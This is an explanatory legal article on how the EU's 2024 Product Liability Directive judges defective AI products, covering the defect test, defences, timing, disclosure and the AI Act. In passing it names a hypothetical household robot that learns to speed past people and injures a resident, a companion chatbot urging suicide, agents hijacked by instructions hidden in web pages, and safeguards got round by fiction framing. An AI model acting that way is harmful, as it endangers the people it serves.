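# The EU's "legitimate safety expectations" standard for defective AI products

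## How the 2024 Directive decides whether an AI product is defective

Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the company that made it. The European Union's common rules on product liability come from Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which the Council adopted when few products contained software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (the 2024 Directive) replaces it for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A directive is an EU law that each Member State has to write into its own statutes. An injured person therefore sues in a national court, while the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gives the binding interpretation of the directive behind the national rules. No court has yet applied the 2024 Directive to an AI system, so for now readers have to work out what it means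 for AI mostly from its text.

Liability under both directives is strict, so it doesn't depend on fault. Article 10(1) of the 2024 Directive requires a claimant to prove that the product was defective, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A company is therefore liable for damage caused by a defective AI system even if it tested the system for two years and followed every accepted practice. Carelessness alone doesn't make a company liable if its product was safe. Lawmakers regarded liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly, according to Recital 2 of the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). (Recitals are the numbered explanations before a directive's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding.)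 Because fault is irrelevant, liability depends largely on what counts as "defective".

### The old test and the new one

Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, a product was defective when it did not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The court had to consider all circumstances, and Article 6 listed three: the product's presentation, its reasonably expected use, and the time when the producer put it into circulation. Article 7(1) of the 2024 Directive keeps the wording about the safety a person is entitled to expect almost unchanged, and adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety "that is required under Union or national law".

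| | 1985 Directive, Article 6 | 2024 Directive, Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Safety a person is entitled to expect | The same, or safety that EU or national law requires |
| Named circumstances | Three | Nine, among them learning after release, interconnection and cybersecurity |
| Moment of assessment | When the producer put the product into circulation | Release, or the end of the manufacturer's control if that comes later |
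| Better products | A later, better product does not alone prove a defect | The same for better products already on sale, and for updates and upgrades |

Because the 2024 Directive keeps the older wording, lawyers can apply much of the earlier case law to AI. The standard is objective. According to recital 30, a court looks to the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so the test is the same no matter how much a victim trusted a driving system. How much safety the public may expect from AI is disputed, and the Directive contains no figure or formula to settle it.

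The second limb lets a claimant avoid that dispute. If a safety law requires an autonomous machine to stop when a person steps into its path, a machine that keeps moving is defective, whatever the public expected. A product that meets every legal requirement can still be defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Compliance excuses the manufacturer only where the legal requirement itself caused the defect (Article 11(1)(d)). The law is less clear when a company breaches a duty that concerns safety only indirectly, such as keeping technical documentation. That breach alone probably does not satisfy the second limb, because the limb covers a lack of required safety.

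### Which products and which manufacturers

The 1985 Directive defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity, and lawyers argued for years over whether that included software. Article 4(1) of the 2024 Directive settles the question by adding software to the definition. Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example of software, and says software counts whether it is stored on a device, accessed through the cloud or supplied as a subscription service. Information is still excluded, which leaves a hard question about whether a chatbot's answers are covered. The rules also exclude free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

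A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Under Recital 13, AI system "providers", the EU AI Act's term for developers, also count as manufacturers. More than one company can be liable for the same harm. If a firm builds a medical app on another developer's model, and the model makes the app defective, a patient harmed by it can claim from both.

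A company can also become a manufacturer under Article 8(2) if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result. A modification is substantial if product safety rules treat it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, Article 4(18) requires both that the change affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and that it alters or raises the risk. Recital 39 is looser because it treats a change of function, an effect on compliance with safety rules and a change of risk profile as alternatives. This difference could matter for a firm that retrains a chatbot to refuse fewer dangerous requests. The retraining clearly changes the chatbot's risk profile, but it is debatable whether it changes the chatbot's performance or purpose. A court would have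 to start from the article, which is the binding text.

### The circumstances a court weighs

Article 7(2) lists nine circumstances, but a court may consider others. Several resemble those in the 1985 Directive. Presentation still counts, but a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by warning of every conceivable side effect. Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. The court also considers the needs of the intended users, any recall, and, for a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, its failure to do so. A recall counts as evidence but does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. The other four circumstances are the most directly relevant to AI.

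**Learning after release.** Point (c) concerns "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product reaches the market. The wording is neutral on whether this ability raises or lowers the safety people may expect. Under recital 32, the public may legitimately expect a manufacturer to design software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This leaves little room for a manufacturer to argue that people expect less of a learning product because everyone knows it makes mistakes early on. It also shifts attention from the harmful act to the design that allowed it, including what limits the manufacturer placed on learning. Many AI systems do not learn continuously from their users but change when the developer ships a new model or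 connects a new tool. Because point (c) includes new features, it seems broad enough to cover both kinds of change.

**Interconnection.** Under point (d), the court considers the reasonably foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Recital 32 refers to smart homes, where a thermostat, a lock and a voice assistant exchange signals. An AI agent that operates other companies' programs raises the same issue on a larger scale. Its developer can hardly claim that faulty data from one of those programs was unforeseeable. Internet access is not itself part of the product, but according to recital 17, a product that doesn't stay safe when it loses its connection could be defective.

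**The moment of assessment.** The 1985 Directive judged a product by the safety people could expect when the producer released it. Article 7(2)(e) of the 2024 Directive keeps that rule for products that leave the manufacturer's control on release. If the manufacturer retains control after release, the relevant moment is when that control ends. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it changes the product, authorises someone else to change it, or "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". A company that could send updates but never does is therefore still in control. For an AI system that runs on the developer's own servers, control would normally last as long as the service. The Directive does not specify the relevant moment for a product that is still under the manufacturer's control when it injures someone. The natural reading is that the court judges it by the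 safety people may expect at the time of the accident.

On that reading, an AI system released in 2027 may have to meet the expectations of 2031. Article 7(3) limits this effect by providing that a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better product or an update exists. Without that rule, developers would give claimants a winning argument each time they improved a model, and would have some reason to hold improvements back. Because of the word "sole", a claimant could still cite a newer model as evidence that a safer design was feasible, provided the claim also rests on something else.

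**Cybersecurity.** Point (f) covers product safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety. A vulnerability can therefore be a defect even if the product works perfectly until someone attacks it. The attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim (Article 13(1)). This probably matters for AI agents, which an attacker can sometimes hijack by hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent processes. The 2024 Directive does not mention such attacks, but if a hijacked agent deletes someone's private files, the weakness should arguably count no less than a flaw in ordinary code.

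### The defences, and what control does to them

Even after a claimant has proved a defect, damage and causation, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving one of the exemptions in Article 11. Two of them matter most for AI.

The later-defect defence in Article 11(1)(c) applies if the defect probably did not exist when the manufacturer released the product. It suits a product such as a kettle that somebody repairs badly five years after the sale. It would have been too generous to AI manufacturers, because a system that changes after release can nearly always become dangerous after release. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence where the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control: a related digital service, software (including updates and upgrades), a lack of updates needed to maintain safety, or a substantial modification. Recital 50 extends this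 to machine-learning algorithms.

According to recital 51, the 2024 Directive imposes no duty to supply updates. But a manufacturer that could supply a necessary safety update and fails to do so cannot argue that the problem arose after the sale. Announcing the end of support would not obviously change this, because the manufacturer's control depends on its ability to supply updates, not on a promise to do so. If the owner ignores an update, the failure is outside the manufacturer's control, and a court may reduce the compensation because of the owner's negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*, the German bill contains a specific rule to that effect.

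The development risks defence in Article 11(1)(e) protects a manufacturer that proves the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a company's own ignorance does not help it. Article 11(2) does not restrict this defence, but the defence is now harder to use because the relevant period includes the time the product was within the manufacturer's control. However, Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer could argue that it need only prove the defect was undiscoverable at release. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which fits better with the rest of the Directive.

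The plain text of the Directive favours manufacturers on whether the defence should cover behaviour that an AI system learned by itself and that nobody could have foreseen. Article 11(1)(e) contains no exception for AI, and lawmakers who took another defence away from software in Article 11(2) could have taken this one away too. A second argument, from principle, is that if no test known to science would have revealed the behaviour, the manufacturer could neither have prevented it nor priced the risk, and liability would come close to open-ended insurance for the public.

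Claimants can answer with recital 32, which specifically concerns unexpected behaviour. If the defence covered such behaviour, the statement that the manufacturer "should remain liable" would not hold in many of the cases lawmakers wrote it for. Claimants can also argue that, even if the particular habit was undiscoverable, the defect was a design that let the system pick up hazardous habits without limit, a danger every developer knows about. The manufacturer, unlike the victim, chose to sell a learning product, profits from it and can watch how it behaves across thousands of users.

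Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how generally the court describes the defect. On the claimant's broad description, the defence could hardly ever succeed for a learning product, because everyone knows in advance that such a product may do something unexpected. On the manufacturer's narrower description, it could succeed very often, because each learned habit is new in its details. A court might take a middle course and ask whether existing methods of testing and monitoring could have revealed that *kind* of behaviour. On the wider reading of the relevant period, the defect becomes discoverable once the first accidents are known. The defence then fails for later accidents involving products still under the manufacturer's control, which leaves only the first victims' losses in dispute.

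Article 18 lets Member States deny the development risks defence in their own territory. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of products, and the new laws must be proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could in principle deny the defence for self-learning robots, but it would first have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion.

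### One robot under both directives

A hypothetical household robot carries laundry and dishes and adapts to the home it works in. Its maker sells it in January 2027 and updates it every month. During 2028 the robot learns to finish sooner by not slowing down near people, and in June of that year it knocks a resident down the stairs.

If the 1985 Directive still governed the sale, the court would look back to January 2027, when the robot slowed down for people as it should. The maker would argue that the defect arose later. The resident would have to reply that it was there from the start, because the learning program had no firm limit on speed near humans. That argument is respectable and might win, but the maker could then fall back on the development risks defence. The court would then consider only what was known in January 2027, and not what engineers learned about such habits over the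 next seventeen months.

Under the 2024 Directive, the robot has never left the maker's control, because the maker can still update it. The court can take its capacity to learn into account and judge it by the safety people are entitled to expect in June 2028. A robot that charges past someone on a staircase would fail that test on almost any view. The maker cannot use the later-defect defence, because the defect lies in software it still controls. If the maker had noticed the same behaviour in other homes and sent no correction, the missing update would also rule out that defence. The only defence left is the development risks defence, which would require the maker to show that the most advanced knowledge available up to the accident could not have revealed the problem. Reports of the same behaviour from other households would make that very difficult.

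If the maker had instead shut down its update system in December 2027 and could no longer reach the robot, its control would have ended before the habit formed. The later-defect defence would be available again, and the resident would again have to show that the flaw was in the original design. Most of the difference between the two directives in this example depends on whether the maker could still send an update.

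### When the new rules start to apply

As first published, the 2024 Directive applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 Directive continues to govern only products released before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), dated 7 May, closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

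An AI system already on the market in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules, though perhaps not permanently. Recitals 39 and 40 treat a substantially modified product as a new product. If the modification comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning, the modified product counts as supplied when the change is made. A chatbot from 2025 that is substantially modified in 2027 should then come under the 2024 Directive. The articles are less direct, because Article 2(1) depends on when a product is placed on the market, which is defined as its *first* supply. Article 17 supports the recitals, however, because it starts a new ten-year limit for claims when a substantially modified product is supplied. Routine updates change neither the applicable rules nor the time limit. Developers who replace a product's underlying model every few months but keep its name can expect disputes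 over which replacements were substantial.

The German government's bill of 25 February, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), proposed the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the Bundestag would vote on 8 October, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that parliament passed the bill. The law appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October.

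Austria is late in transposing the 2024 Directive. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that a ministerial draft had reached the Austrian Parliament on 23 October and that consultation had closed on 12 November. Parliament's website still showed neither a government bill nor a vote. Under settled CJEU case law, a private person cannot rely on an untransposed directive against another private party. Someone injured in Austria by a newly released AI product before the new statute takes effect may therefore have to sue under the Product Liability Act of 1988, which Austrian courts would have to interpret in line with the 2024 Directive as far as the Act's wording allows.

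## What safety people are entitled to expect from AI: three readings

Recital 30 of the European Union's adopted text refers to the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and the word "entitled" causes most of the difficulty. A survey could show what people expect of a medical chatbot, but not what they have a right to expect, and many people have no settled expectation of a new kind of AI system. A judge therefore has to find the standard somewhere else. European lawyers disagree about whether to look at the entitlement alone, weigh risks against benefits, or compare the system with people or other systems doing the same job. These approaches can give opposite answers about the same accident, though some writers combine them.

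### Entitlement alone

On the simplest reading, the court asks whether the product poses a risk and whether the public may reasonably expect that risk to be absent. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) accepts that Article 7(1) may have this meaning. The definition concerns how software behaves in operation, so a claimant would not have to inspect the code, compare it with a "correct" version or show that the developer could have built it differently. This helps claimants most with machine learning, where there is usually no single faulty line to find.

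The strongest argument for this reading is that it keeps liability strict. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, describes product liability as an obligation of result, meaning that the manufacturer has to deliver a safe product and careful work towards one is not enough. A court that asks whether a safer design was affordable comes close to asking whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably, which is a question lawmakers wanted to exclude.

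Older case law also supports this reading. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court applied the 1985 Directive to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. It held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though nobody could then detect the virus in a particular bag.

The weakness of the entitlement reading is that its results are hard to predict. Two judges can ask what the public may expect of the same product, reach opposite answers and justify them in much the same words. The European Law Institute concedes that the standard leaves the required level of safety almost entirely to the courts, and that in most software cases the answer is not immediately apparent.

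### Weighing risks against benefits

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, argues that a court cannot decide what safety people are entitled to expect without a risk-benefit test. Ordinary people have no specific expectations of many products, so their actual expectations cannot settle the question. Under an objective standard, the court still has to decide which precautions the public is entitled to. That standard has to require an optimal level of safety rather than every possible precaution, since a car that never exceeded 20 km/h would be very safe but nearly useless. To identify the optimal level, the court needs to know which precautions were available, what they cost and how much risk they would have removed.

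Wagner also finds support in the Directive's provisions on foreseeable use, the moment of assessment, better products and the development risks defence. These all direct the court to what the manufacturer could have known and done before the accident, which would be odd in a law concerned only with the result. Wagner accepts that a court needs no weighing when a single unit departs from its maker's specification, as with an exploding bottle. But *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) points out that AI errors usually occur in every copy of the model, which makes them possible design defects.

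National courts disagree about whether to weigh a product's risks against its benefits. Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted this approach for design defects in 2009, in a case about airbags that inflated without a collision. The English High Court leaned the same way in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, moving away from its earlier blood ruling. According to Wagner, the French Cour de cassation has refused to weigh risks and benefits when deciding whether a medicine is defective.

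For AI, the main objection is practical. Mayrhofer observes in *Product Liability in the Age of AI* that it is hard to determine whether a measure such as different training data would have brought a safety gain that outweighed its cost. A mechanic can often say what a stronger brake cable would have done, but an engineer may have to retrain a large model to find out the effect of different data, and the new version may behave worse in other respects.

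### Measuring the AI against people or other systems

A court can also give the standard content by comparing the system's performance with how well others do the same job. It can compare either the one decision that caused the harm or all the system's decisions together.

Hacker, writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal for the Directive, illustrates the difference with a fatal Tesla crash from May 2016. The car's Autopilot mistook a truck crossing the road for a distant bridge. No driver in a normal state would have done that, so a court that compares the single decision with a human's would find a defect. This approach is easy to explain to a victim and gives developers a reason to look for strange errors, but Hacker rejects it. If a system cut accidents by 90 percent but still made this one rare mistake, which would be costly to remove, a court that found it defective might keep a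 life-saving product off the road. The approach is also somewhat arbitrary, since the victim's injury is the same whether or not a human would have made the error.

Hacker would compare error rates across every device that runs the model, but does not think that beating the average human should be enough. If it were, manufacturers would have no legal incentive to improve once they had passed that point. So the comparison only sorts the cases:

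- A system that performs worse than people is presumed defective. The manufacturer can rebut this by showing that the system improves on the situation without it and that no reasonable alternative design existed. An imperfect cancer detector might pass in a region with no doctors. A hospital could not use the same argument to replace staff it could realistically hire.
- A system that performs better than people still fails if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the error. It must also have some positive social use, and the manufacturer must warn of the errors that remain.

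Both cases depend largely on a risk-benefit test, so this reading differs less from Wagner's than it first appears. The presumption is Hacker's own proposal. Article 10 of the 2024 Directive contains no presumption for below-human performance, though a court could treat such performance as strong evidence.

Mayrhofer doubts that the comparison will always be possible. A self-driving car may be safer than human drivers in regular traffic but less safe in situations that are new to it. Language models differ so much in their strengths that it is hard to say which are comparable.

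### *Boston Scientific* and identical copies of a model

The CJEU has not chosen between these readings. Its most relevant judgment is *Boston Scientific* (2015), which concerned pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The manufacturer had discovered that a seal in some pacemaker models could degrade and let the battery run down early, and that a switch in some defibrillator models could stick. Surgeons replaced several patients' implants, and German health insurers sued to recover the costs, although nobody had shown that the removed devices were faulty.

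The Court held that where products of this kind belong to a series with a potential defect, a national court may classify any device in the series as defective without proof that the device itself is faulty. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Cuando un aparato médico presenta un posible defecto* (2015), the manufacturer must also pay for replacement where this is necessary to restore the safety a person is entitled to expect. The Court relied on the devices' function, the patients' vulnerability and the abnormally severe harm a defect could cause. In *Defective Products*, West (2015) read the ruling as covering only products with all these features. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) also read it as limited to life-sustaining devices, but raised the question of whether national courts would extend it.

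Recital 30 partly answers this question. It covers products with an especially high risk of causing damage, and gives life-sustaining medical devices only as an example. However, it refers to a series in which one product is "already proven to be defective", whereas in *Boston Scientific* a potential defect was enough. The recital therefore seems to cover more products than the judgment but require more proof of a defect.

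This reasoning is in one respect easier to apply to an AI model than to a pacemaker. One pacemaker's seal may hold while another's fails, but unmodified copies of a model are identical, so they share any flaw. A claimant hardly needs a special rule to show that a flaw found in one copy is also in another. The court only has to check that both copies have the same version and settings and that neither has learned separately since release.

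The harder step is deciding whether there is a flaw at all. A leaking seal is plainly a fault, but a wrong answer from a model that is right 95 percent of the time may be one of the errors everyone knew it would make. Someone first has to decide that the error rate, or this kind of error, is unacceptable, and *Boston Scientific* gives little guidance on that. Few users would have a comparable cost to claim either, because deleting a suspect app is free. The judgment fits best where AI controls an implant that only surgery can replace.

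Supporters of the entitlement reading can fairly point out that the Court based its high standard on the patients' situation and did not ask what a better seal would have cost. But this gives their reading only limited support, because nobody had asked the Court to compare designs.

### One skin-check app, three readings

The figures in this example are invented. A phone app examines photographs of moles and tells users whether to see a doctor. It misses 50 out of 1,000 melanomas, while doctors miss 100. A rival app misses 30 but raises more false alarms. A woman whom the first app wrongly reassured sues after her cancer has spread.

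Recital 30 says that fitness for use is not the test, so the manufacturer might begin by arguing that missing a melanoma makes the app less useful but not unsafe, because the app didn't cause the user's cancer. But the Directive makes an exception for products meant to prevent damage, which probably covers an app for catching cancer early.

**Entitlement alone.** The court asks whether the public is entitled to expect such an app not to give a false all-clear. The claimant can argue that a false all-clear is worse than no answer, because it stopped her from seeing a doctor, and the manufacturer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect diagnosis from a photograph. If the mole looked like a textbook melanoma, she should probably win. If it was unusual, the outcome is hard to predict. The European Law Institute uses a very similar app as an illustration and leaves national courts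 to decide whether such an app should be free from the risk of error.

**Risk and benefit.** The rival app is evidence that a manufacturer could have avoided 20 of the 50 misses. Suppose it also raises 4,000 more false alarms, or 200 for each extra melanoma it finds. That trade looks worthwhile if a false alarm means a ten-minute examination, but less clearly so if it usually means minor surgery. The manufacturer might not need a better model, because it could lower the score at which the app recommends a visit. That change would take almost no programming, so the whole argument would be about the false alarms.

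**Performance.** Over all its decisions, the app misses half as many melanomas as doctors do. If each case is judged separately, the result depends on whether a competent doctor would have recognised that particular melanoma. If doctors would have caught 40 of the 50 melanomas that the app missed, those 40 patients would all win, even though the app catches 90 that doctors miss. The app performs worse than the rival, but under Article 7(3) the rival's existence cannot be the sole reason for finding a defect. On Hacker's version, the court would then return to the question about false alarms.

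How safe the app looks also depends on what it is compared with. A doctor is the right benchmark if users would otherwise have seen one. If most of them would have done nothing, the app looks far better. The manufacturer's advertising may show which group it was aiming at.

Every system makes errors like these at some rate, so a court will struggle to assess them without numbers, and the single-case comparison seems the least suitable approach. The entitlement reading works better for behaviour that hardly anyone would defend even if it were rare, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide.

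### Unavoidable errors and a rising standard

Defects are the exception in traditional products, but the European Law Institute warns that errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable, so courts should apply the entitlement reading with caution. A product that causes harm is not necessarily defective, because the standard does not require absolute safety.

It is less clear that an unavoidable error should excuse the manufacturer. The blood ruling did not accept that excuse. Mayrhofer describes a self-driving car that meets every written standard, causes fewer accidents than human drivers and competing cars, and could not reasonably have been made safer. If it hits a pedestrian, a court may well find no defect, in which case the manufacturer pays nothing. Mayrhofer considers this unfair and inefficient, since the manufacturer could have insured against the loss or spread it through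 prices. She proposes a new kind of liability that requires no defect, for particularly dangerous products only, rather than a broader definition of "defective".

Developers cannot remove every error from a large model, but they can often reduce errors of a particular kind. A manufacturer that argues that errors are unavoidable should have to show this for the kind of error that caused the harm.

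What is unavoidable also changes quickly. The European Law Institute, citing work by Jean-Sébastien Borghetti and Hacker, expects the pace of progress to make the threshold particularly difficult to set. A human benchmark barely changes from year to year, so AI systems can surpass it. A benchmark based on the best available system changes with every release, and Hacker warns that if only the industry leader counted as safe, it would take the whole market. Article 7(3) rules out that extreme. Between these two benchmarks, a court could ask which improvements a manufacturer could reasonably have adopted by the relevant date. A safeguard that most competitors already use would then raise the standard, but one laboratory's unpublished breakthrough probably would not.

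### Warnings and known unreliability

Under recital 31, a notice such as "Results may be wrong. Always consult a doctor." cannot make a defective skin-check app safe. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid liability either, because Article 15 of the EU's consolidated text bars terms that limit or exclude liability towards the injured person.

Yet presentation is one of the circumstances a court considers, so information must be able to make some difference. The European Law Institute thinks the Directive does not fully resolve the point. One workable test is whether the information lets the user avoid the danger. If a notice says the app cannot assess moles under a fingernail, the user knows to have those checked elsewhere. A notice that any result may be wrong fails the test, because the user cannot tell which results to distrust, and someone who distrusted them all would have no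 use for the app. This test fits with Hacker's conditions, which require a warning, but only for errors that a reasonable alternative design could not remove.

Manufacturers may also argue that no notice is needed, since everybody knows that AI makes mistakes. That argument would let an industry lower its own legal standard by selling unreliable products for long enough. Common knowledge must still matter, as nobody thinks a kitchen knife is defective because it cuts. But the user of a knife can see the edge, while a false all-clear looks exactly like a correct one. A manufacturer that advertises its app as "better than a doctor" will have even more trouble relying on common knowledge.

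### Children and other vulnerable users

Article 7(2)(h) adds the specific needs of the group for whom the product is intended to the expectations of the public at large. The European Law Institute concludes that a product for children, the elderly or another vulnerable group should be safer than one for the average person, and *Boston Scientific* supports the same conclusion. A talking toy would have to meet a higher standard than an office assistant, even if both ran on the same model.

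The intended users of a general-purpose chatbot are harder to identify. If a developer's terms restrict its chatbot to adults but many teenagers use it, the developer will say that teenagers are not the intended group. A claimant could respond that the teenagers' use was reasonably foreseeable, and recital 31 mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. The claimant may not need that argument if the product is a companion chatbot sold as a remedy for loneliness, because lonely people are the intended users and some of them will be in crisis.

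Point (h) is also a reason for courts not to rely on averages alone. One of Hacker's examples of a possible design error is a face recognition system that fails for people above a certain age. Similarly, if most of the skin-check app's 50 misses were on dark skin, the app would be a poor product for many of its intended users, even though its overall figure would be better than the doctors'.

### What only the CJEU can settle

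Only the CJEU can decide, for the whole Union, whether national courts must, may or must not weigh risks against benefits, although it does not apply the Directive to the facts of a case. The European Law Institute expects that dispute to last until the Court rules. It is also for the Court to decide whether an error's unavoidability counts at all, whether a comparison with humans should cover one decision or all of them, what legal effect a general disclaimer has, and how far the production-series rule extends beyond medical implants. Member States cannot settle these points by statute, because Article 3 forbids them to depart from the Directive's level of protection except where the Directive allows it.

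National courts will decide whether 50 missed melanomas in 1,000 are too many, whether a warning was useful, who a chatbot's intended users were and which safeguards were reasonable at the time. Two courts could disagree about the same app even after the CJEU rules on method. Until the CJEU rules, they may not ask the same questions. A German judge can follow the airbag case and ask about alternative designs, while a French judge can cite the rulings on medicines as a reason not to.

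## Proving a defect, and the harms left uncovered after the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

One of the European Law Institute's illustrations involves most of the Directive's rules on proof. A lonely person, C, uses a companion chatbot run by a provider, P, for comfort and advice. The chatbot strongly suggests suicide as a solution to C's problems, and C attempts suicide and survives with severe injuries.

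Like any claimant under the 2024 Directive, C has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The damage is simple, because Article 6 covers personal injury. To prove the defect and the causal link, C can use the disclosure rules in Article 9 and the presumptions in Article 10.

### Getting the evidence

C probably still has the conversation, but not the records of how P designed and tested the chatbot. At a seminar described in Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), said that a parent may see what a chatbot told a child, but it is much harder to know how the company designed the chatbot to respond to a child in distress.

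Under Article 9(1), P must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once C has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The chat log and a hospital record should be enough. C could then ask for P's test results on conversations about self-harm, its instructions to the model and complaints from other users. According to recital 42, disclosure includes documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying existing evidence. A court could therefore order a count of similar conversations, though probably not new experiments on the model. It can also require P to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if it consists of several million lines of logs.

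Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by allowing access only to redacted documents. Article 9 covers only the parties to the case, so if P built its chatbot on another company's model, C may also have to sue that company, as the maker of a defective component, to get its test records. P can also request evidence from C under Article 9(2), and in a case like this it will probably want C's medical history.

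### When the court presumes a defect

Under Article 10(2), the court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, the product breaches a mandatory safety rule, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The presumption is rebuttable, which means the court treats the defect as established unless the defendant disproves it.

The first ground stops a company from benefiting by withholding evidence. But a company only has to disclose what it has, so one that lawfully deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing to withhold. Recital 46 helps the claimant if the product had no means of keeping logs that EU or national law required, because this breaches a safety rule.

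The recital's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The European Law Institute observes that this ground requires some understanding of what the product should never do. For a chatbot, encouraging suicide is about as clear an example as there is. P might reply that the software worked as designed because it kept the conversation going in the user's own tone, but C is complaining about that design. P has a better argument if C got round the safeguards by presenting the subject as fiction. The court would then have to decide whether such use was reasonably foreseeable. Under recital 46, reasonably foreseeable use includes "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

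Under this wording, C must also show that the malfunction *caused* the damage before the court will presume the defect. This is easy when a bottle explodes, but in C's case causation is the harder thing to prove.

### The human decision between output and injury

Once C has established a defect, courts must presume causation under Article 10(3) if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Recital 47 says courts should rely mainly on similar cases, but few involve chatbots. Most of those lawsuits are American, and many have settled. P could argue that people attempt suicide for many reasons and that most of them never used a companion chatbot. However, the presumption depends on the damage this kind of defect typically causes, not on the usual causes of suicide, and self-harm is the obvious danger of a chatbot that recommends it.

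The greater difficulty is that C made the final decision. The European Law Institute calls such risks "intermediated" and says that neither the old directive nor the new one deals with them. National law determines which causes count, and the tests differ. Some courts require a foreseeable result, while others require a direct or "adequate" cause. The CJEU accepts these differences as long as they do not undermine the Directive's effectiveness.

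P can therefore argue that a voluntary act breaks the causal chain, especially if something else, such as bullying, also contributed. C can answer that the act was foreseeable, because P offered the chatbot to lonely people. A 2020 study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller, which the Institute cites, supports C by treating people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of how the software operates. This seems the better view, since finding the chatbot defective for urging people towards suicide would achieve very little if the court then refused compensation because C had followed the advice.

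Even if the court accepts causation, it may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault (Article 13(2)). An act in a mental health crisis may not count as fault. The rule favours victims more when somebody else made the intervening decision. In another of the Institute's illustrations, a hospital's AI system classifies cancerous tissue as healthy and the patient gets treatment too late. Even if a doctor should have noticed the error, the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced if the defect was also a cause of the harm (Article 13(1)).

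If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, in particular for technical or scientific reasons, Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided C shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. Recital 48 makes the difficulty condition fairly easy to meet. It lists machine learning as an example of complex technology, and C must give arguments for the difficulty but need not prove it or explain how the AI works.

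The claim could fail on the second condition. If C's messages show no suicidal thoughts until the chatbot raises the subject in the third week, causation looks likely. If C had already attempted suicide a month before downloading the app, the court might well find that the chatbot's contribution was possible but not likely.

Article 10(4) also helps claimants more in some countries than in others. It helps a lot where courts normally require a high degree of probability, because claimants have to show only that a fact is likely. It may change little in Ireland, where civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not. P can try to rebut any of these presumptions and could still raise the development risks defence.

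### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The remaining ground for presuming a defect is breach of a mandatory safety rule, and the obvious source of such rules is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its requirements can count as safety required by law under Article 7(1) of the Product Liability Directive. Under Article 10(2)(b) of that directive, the court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. This presumption can cover breaches that are not dangerous in themselves, such as a missing log.

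Many of the Act's most useful requirements, such as those on risk management, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

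Until those dates, claimants cannot rely on the high-risk duties as safety "required" by law. The gap will last longer for some products, because under Article 111 of the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A claimant could still cite a postponed duty as evidence of what the public is entitled to expect. The manufacturer would reply that lawmakers chose not to impose the duty yet. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because missing standards may justify delaying paperwork and inspections but do not make the systems safer.

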